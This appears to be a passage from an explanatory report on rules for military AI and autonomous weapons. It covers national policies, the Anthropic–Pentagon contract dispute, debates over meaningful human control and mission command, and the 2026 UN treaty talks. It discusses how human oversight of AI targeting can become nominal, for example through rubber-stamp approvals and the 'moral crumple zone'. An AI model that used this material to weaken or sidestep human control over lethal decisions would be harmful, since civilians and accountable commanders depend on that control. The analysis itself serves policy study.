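NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, sets out six principles for the alliance's members: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are worded much like the Pentagon's ethical principles and do not require a person to approve each attack. NATO leaves such rules to its members and to the commanders who set the conditions for each operation.

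China has stated its position mainly in papers for UN talks. In 2022 it proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control at any stage, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expect. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must remain under human control, so that a person can suspend it at any time.

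If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the category is very small, because few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. A drone swarm with an off switch would fall outside it, even if nobody had time to use the switch. China also said in a 2021 paper on military AI that relevant weapons should remain under human control. It has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 showing how its own forces apply these ideas.

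Israel hasn't published one either. It has said at the UN talks that human judgment will always be part of developing and using autonomous weapons, but it counts judgment at any stage of a weapon's life, including design and testing. In its reply about Lavender, the Israeli army described a stricter rule for software that helps find targets, under which an analyst must examine each target. On paper, this is the clearest requirement among these countries that a human review each target, but it's hard to enforce because it doesn't specify what the examination must include.

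### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A software company can also try to limit what a military does with its product. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under an agreement worth up to $200 million that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

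Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no person involved. The company offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude in either way. They objected to a supplier having a say in military operations, and argued that the law and the department's own policies should set the limits.

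In late February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. The threats included using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Amodei refused. On the 27th, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The strikes on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use inside Maven.

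OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allows all lawful uses but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every engagement, this clause permits more than Anthropic's did. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies as they stood at the time, so a looser directive would not change what the contract allows.

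Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon contracts that spring, although other agencies could use its products.

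The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, since elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, and a commander can't stop during an operation to negotiate with a supplier. The supplier's concern was also reasonable, because three months after the Pentagon offered its policy as a sufficient safeguard, the president ordered it to rewrite that policy. Just Security argues more narrowly that the public can't judge such disputes while the two sides use "autonomous weapon" in different senses.

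The dispute was also limited to the last step before an attack. Anthropic's terms let Claude help analysts and planners, as long as people made the final decision. Neither the company's limits nor the Pentagon's policy specified what those people had to know before deciding.

### The rules compared

None of the published rules states a minimum time for a person's review or a maximum age for target data:

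| Rule | What it covers | When a person need not approve each attack | Test of time or data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not separate decision-support software | When the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and has passed senior review, or has an exemption or waiver | Limits the time and area of an engagement and requires auditable data sources |
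| Senate committee proposal | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Same standard, if operators can supervise and stop the weapon; never for nuclear launch | Realistic testing and records of targeting data |
| House committee proposal | AI that supports or influences decisions about force | Depends on guidelines the Pentagon would write | Depends on the same guidelines |
| UK weapons policy | Systems that identify, select and attack targets | When limits set in advance suit the context | None |
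| UK JSP 936 | AI throughout defence, including advice | Not specified | General duties to assess risk and show reliability |
| NATO principles | AI that the alliance and its members use | Not specified | General duty to test reliability |
| China's UN papers | Lethal autonomous weapons | When people can suspend the weapon at any time | None |
| Israel's UN statements | Autonomous weapons | When people have exercised judgment at other stages | None |
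| Israeli army's stated rule | Software that helps to find targets | Never, because an analyst must examine each target | Independent examination, of no stated length |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Military use of Claude | Never, if Claude would select and attack targets without people | None |

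## The dispute over human control of targeting

The differences between national rules reflect a long-running argument about what human approval is for. Some people want a person to approve each attack on human beings because they think no machine should decide to kill. Others believe that people can exercise judgement earlier, that no army will be able to accept the delay of waiting for approval, or that a hurried approval mainly determines who gets the blame.

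### Approval of every attack on people

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have power over life and death because they have no morality and cannot die. On this view, a person facing death is entitled to have another person decide, who could choose mercy.

Critics reply that artillery shells already kill people whom the gunners never see. They also doubt that a man wrongly listed as a fighter gains any dignity from an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is male. Heyns's argument can still hold in both cases, because a gunner or an officer can refuse. But on that reasoning the human must actually decide whether to attack, and a signature alone does not guarantee that this happens.

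A second argument concerns accountability. The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote in 2007 that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not predict the choice, or the commander, who did not make it, and that punishing the machine would be pointless. The usual answer is that the law can hold the commander responsible for launching the weapon, much as it holds an owner responsible for a dangerous dog. That approach works well for compensation but less well for a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove what the commander knew.

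The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) bases its argument more on the circumstances in which autonomous weapons would be used. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and a person can gain that protection within seconds. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and armed groups would acquire them.

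The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships, but not things that are military only because of how someone is using them. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike.

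The ICRC's ban would not protect the crew of a tank, though they are people too. The ban therefore fits concerns about the difficulty of identifying targets better than it fits Heyns's argument about dignity.

Ramos (2026) argues from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. In August 2009, the US Army Ranger platoon Ramos led was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both the snipers and the machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

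Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by pointing out contradictions between the reports, but would not let it make the decision. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. On a damaged street, a crouching child could be hurt, hiding or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to judge which. Ramos rejects the view that more data and computing power will enable AI to make that judgment.

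The incident is weak support for that conclusion, because a trained leader with several sources of information still made the wrong decision. The sources agreed, so thinking harder about them might not have helped. The incident better supports using software to look for conflicts between reports before a person decides. It is also an example of accountability, since Ramos immediately told the commander who had made the decision.

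Supporters of autonomy can reply that a machine need not be perfect to do better than soldiers who have been fighting for 20 hours. A fair comparison would require testing both in realistic simulated close combat, with role-players acting as civilians and surrendering soldiers.

### Judgment exercised before the shot

The United States and Israel hold that people can exercise judgement when they design, test and order the use of a weapon, without approving each shot. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's 2019 description of how air forces plan strikes supports this position. A pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud at night may know very little about the target, but intelligence staff, lawyers and weapons specialists have already made most of the judgements. Looking only at the pilot therefore gives a misleading picture of human control.

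Decisions made earlier can also be better. Engineers and lawyers might spend months agreeing on a rule that a ship's missiles may not fire automatically at anything climbing. That rule could protect an airliner more reliably than an officer who has ten seconds to decide in a room full of people shouting.

But early judgements cover only what someone foresaw. Dividing the work also makes it easier for each person to assume that another has checked the facts, as happened before the Belgrade embassy bombing. If human judgement at any stage is enough, a government can truthfully claim that people are exercising it even when nobody knows what a weapon is about to hit.

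### An opponent who will not wait

In 2001 Thomas Adams, a former US Army officer, predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Rivalry strengthens the argument because even if both sides would prefer to keep human approval, neither may want to be slower than the other.

Approval does not always delay an attack, though. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs ten minutes to reach a target 30 km away. An officer can spend one of those minutes checking the target without delaying the attack, provided the radio link holds. Enough reviewers can also handle large numbers of targets. Five officers working separately can check 60 targets an hour, spending five minutes on each target.

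The argument is more convincing when drones fight other drones at close range, or when an enemy jams the link to the operator. Drones have nobody on board, so most moral objections to automatic fire between them are weak. Jamming is the harder case, because an army that insists on human approval for attacks on people has to accept that some of its drones will turn back.

Two rivals could in principle agree to keep requiring human approval for attacks on people, though compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs approval to attack, and its owner can change that with a software update. Records of each engagement would help, if an army were willing to show them to an inspector.

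### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the machine and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. In much of the public discussion, people blamed the pilots, although years of automation had left them with few chances to practise flying by hand at that height.

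Military cases can follow the same pattern. After a Patriot missile shot down an F-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer. An officer who approves 60 targets an hour from a screen could similarly be held responsible for each strike without having much chance to prevent a bad one.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning fits the experiments in which civilians followed wrong advice from a machine.

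There are still good reasons to keep the approver. Without one, the organisation might escape blame altogether. People who are free to disagree sometimes prevent mistakes, and a required signature leaves a record for investigators. The better remedy is to hold people responsible for what they control. A commander who sets a rate of 60 approvals an hour should sign for that rate and answer for the mistakes it makes likely.

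### One attack under two standards

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American defence analysts, proposed three conditions for it. First, people must make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its users must have trained with it.

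The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven suggested another test in 2018. It requires that a system respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, and that at least one person understand the system and accept responsibility for what it does.

Suppose a mortar in a wood is firing at a company of soldiers. The company has a loitering munition that can circle over the wood for ten minutes and attack anything it recognises as a mortar. Under the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the commander could check the map, rely on the weapon's test results, limit the search to the wood and launch. If the weapon has passed its reviews, nobody has to see which object it finds.

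Meaningful human control would require the commander to know enough about the wood to answer for whatever the weapon hit. Some supporters would accept the launch if a drone had just filmed the whole wood and shown only the mortar and its crew. If villagers might be sheltering under the trees, the commander would need to see the target and have time to call off the attack.

The two standards would rarely lead to different decisions about a missile approaching a ship on an empty sea. They differ most when the commander knows little about who is nearby. They also differ in scope. An officer who approves a building as a target after glancing at its label is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to that officer's targeting software.

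Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" specifies how much control or judgement people must exercise. But "meaningful" control implies a minimum that people must keep even when short of time, while a commander could argue that very little judgement is "appropriate" in an emergency.

### Meaningful human command

Some researchers think control is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail of what the machines do. The researchers expect people to move from controlling each action to commanding missions as robots become more capable.

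Hepworth and colleagues model their proposal on mission command, which NATO and many Western armies have adopted. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and how much risk is acceptable. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues use Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. An advantage of the proposal is that it places responsibility on the person who set the mission instead of on an operator with seconds to react.

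A mission is a harder test when the facts change after the order. Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to destroy rocket launchers along a road before dawn so that a column of troops can pass safely. The order forbids attacks within 200 metres of a house.

| What changes | A lieutenant who knows the purpose | Drones that follow only the words of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Families fleeing the fighting put up tents beside a launcher | Holds fire and reports the tents | Attack, because the order mentions only houses |
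| The column takes another road | Stops, or asks whether the launchers still matter | Keep attacking |
| The crew of a launcher raises a white flag | Accepts the surrender, or calls someone who can | Attack the launcher with its crew beside it |

Mission command works because subordinates understand why they received an order and can depart from its wording. Australian doctrine treats the commander's intent as indispensable. Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command as applying to machines in some contexts but not in others. A capable AI model that knew the purpose of the rule might well recognise that tents count as homes. Testers could measure how often it does, but only if they thought to include tents in their tests, and a mistake in the software would probably appear in every drone that runs it.

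The commander could reduce the danger by making the order expire after an hour and requiring the drones to query a person when the facts no longer fit it. Both conditions are sensible, but each brings a person back into decisions during the mission. The proposal is most convincing when the drones have a communications link for referring these exceptions. If the enemy jams the link, the drones in the second row can't receive word that the column has taken another road, however well they interpret the commander's intent.

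### Votes, summits and a missed deadline

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called on states to agree by the end of 2026 on a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. Delegates were still repeating the appeal two years later, according to the *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). But by March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador chairing the main talks, expected states to miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

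Large majorities in the UN General Assembly support work on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first, opposed the second, as did Russia and Israel.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *A/RES/80/57*, adopted in the 2025 vote, reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. It also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. Resolutions like this carry political weight but do not bind states.

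A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers more than weapons. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan in Seoul in 2024. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

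### What the Geneva talks agreed

The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A group of government experts began meeting on autonomous weapons in 2017, and from 2024 to 2026 it worked on the possible contents of an agreement.

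The July 2026 draft contained much of what the ICRC wanted. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It required human judgement and control, with specific measures to achieve them, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. Weapons also had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and the chair had removed an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

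The experts adopted a weaker version on 4 September, the date given in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and drops a reference to ethics.

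These deletions matter for people who supervise weapons under time pressure. Predictability determines how much a commander can foresee at launch, and traceability determines whether investigators can later work out why a weapon selected a target. States could still demand both as part of human control, but they would have less support in the text for doing so.

Delegates also argued over a change in the draft from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The new order could suggest that something other than a person might exercise the control. In a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate prefers the original wording but accepts the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

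The drafts had already replaced the word "meaningful" with "context-appropriate". UNODA lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Dropping the word made agreement easier, but it also lets a state endorse human control without accepting the minimum that "meaningful" implies.

States still disagreed sharply at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia supported human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing.

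### The November review conference

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

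The expert group received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. This mandate goes further than the discussion mandate Austria feared, because the group must produce a text, but any state can still refuse to make it law. A binding agreement from this process is therefore unlikely before the end of 2028, two years after the Secretary-General's deadline.

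Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric argued for human control in a speech to the UN Security Council.

Support for binding rules had grown before the vote. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them among the convention's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure midway through the conference. JURIST describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to one, so the two counts may measure slightly different things.

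These states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made outside the CCW would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Members could also leave if they felt threatened, as several European states recently did with the landmine treaty because of Russia. An outside treaty could still influence arms makers and allies, even if the states with the largest armies did not join.

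*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, found that the September text would place few direct obligations on companies that develop autonomous weapons. The study recommends further legal review whenever a weapon changes materially, which would cover a software update that altered how a drone recognises its targets.

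### Whether the texts cover advice

The Geneva talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, a definition used in one of the drafts, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The definition excludes software such as Maven or Lavender as long as a person decides whether to attack. It also excludes a missile that flies to coordinates people have chosen, so a treaty that used it would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab.

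If the rules for autonomous weapons become strict, this limit would let an army avoid them by adding an operator who accepts every target within seconds. The weapon would no longer count as autonomous, so the requirements for testing and human control would not apply to it. The army could also blame the operator for any errors.

Negotiators could close much of the loophole by counting an operator's intervention only if the operator has the time and information to refuse. That would help with weapons, but software that only proposes targets would probably still need separate rules. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new UN forum on military uses of AI in general, where states could discuss such rules. The REAIM principles also apply beyond weapons, but they are voluntary.

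No published account of these texts mentions a minimum time for human review or a maximum age for target data. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the September measures are based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. This requirement is the closest the text comes to an information standard, and it concerns the weapon more than the facts about a particular target.

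Diplomats have a practical reason to avoid requiring a fixed review time. Twenty seconds may be more than enough to decide whether to shoot down a missile but far too short to decide whether to strike a house. A rule about records would be easier to apply to both planned and urgent attacks. It could require militaries to record when someone last checked how each proposed ground target was being used and, for each approval, how long the reviewer had the evidence open. Other states could not easily verify these records during a war, but a country's own commanders, courts and legislators could use them afterwards.
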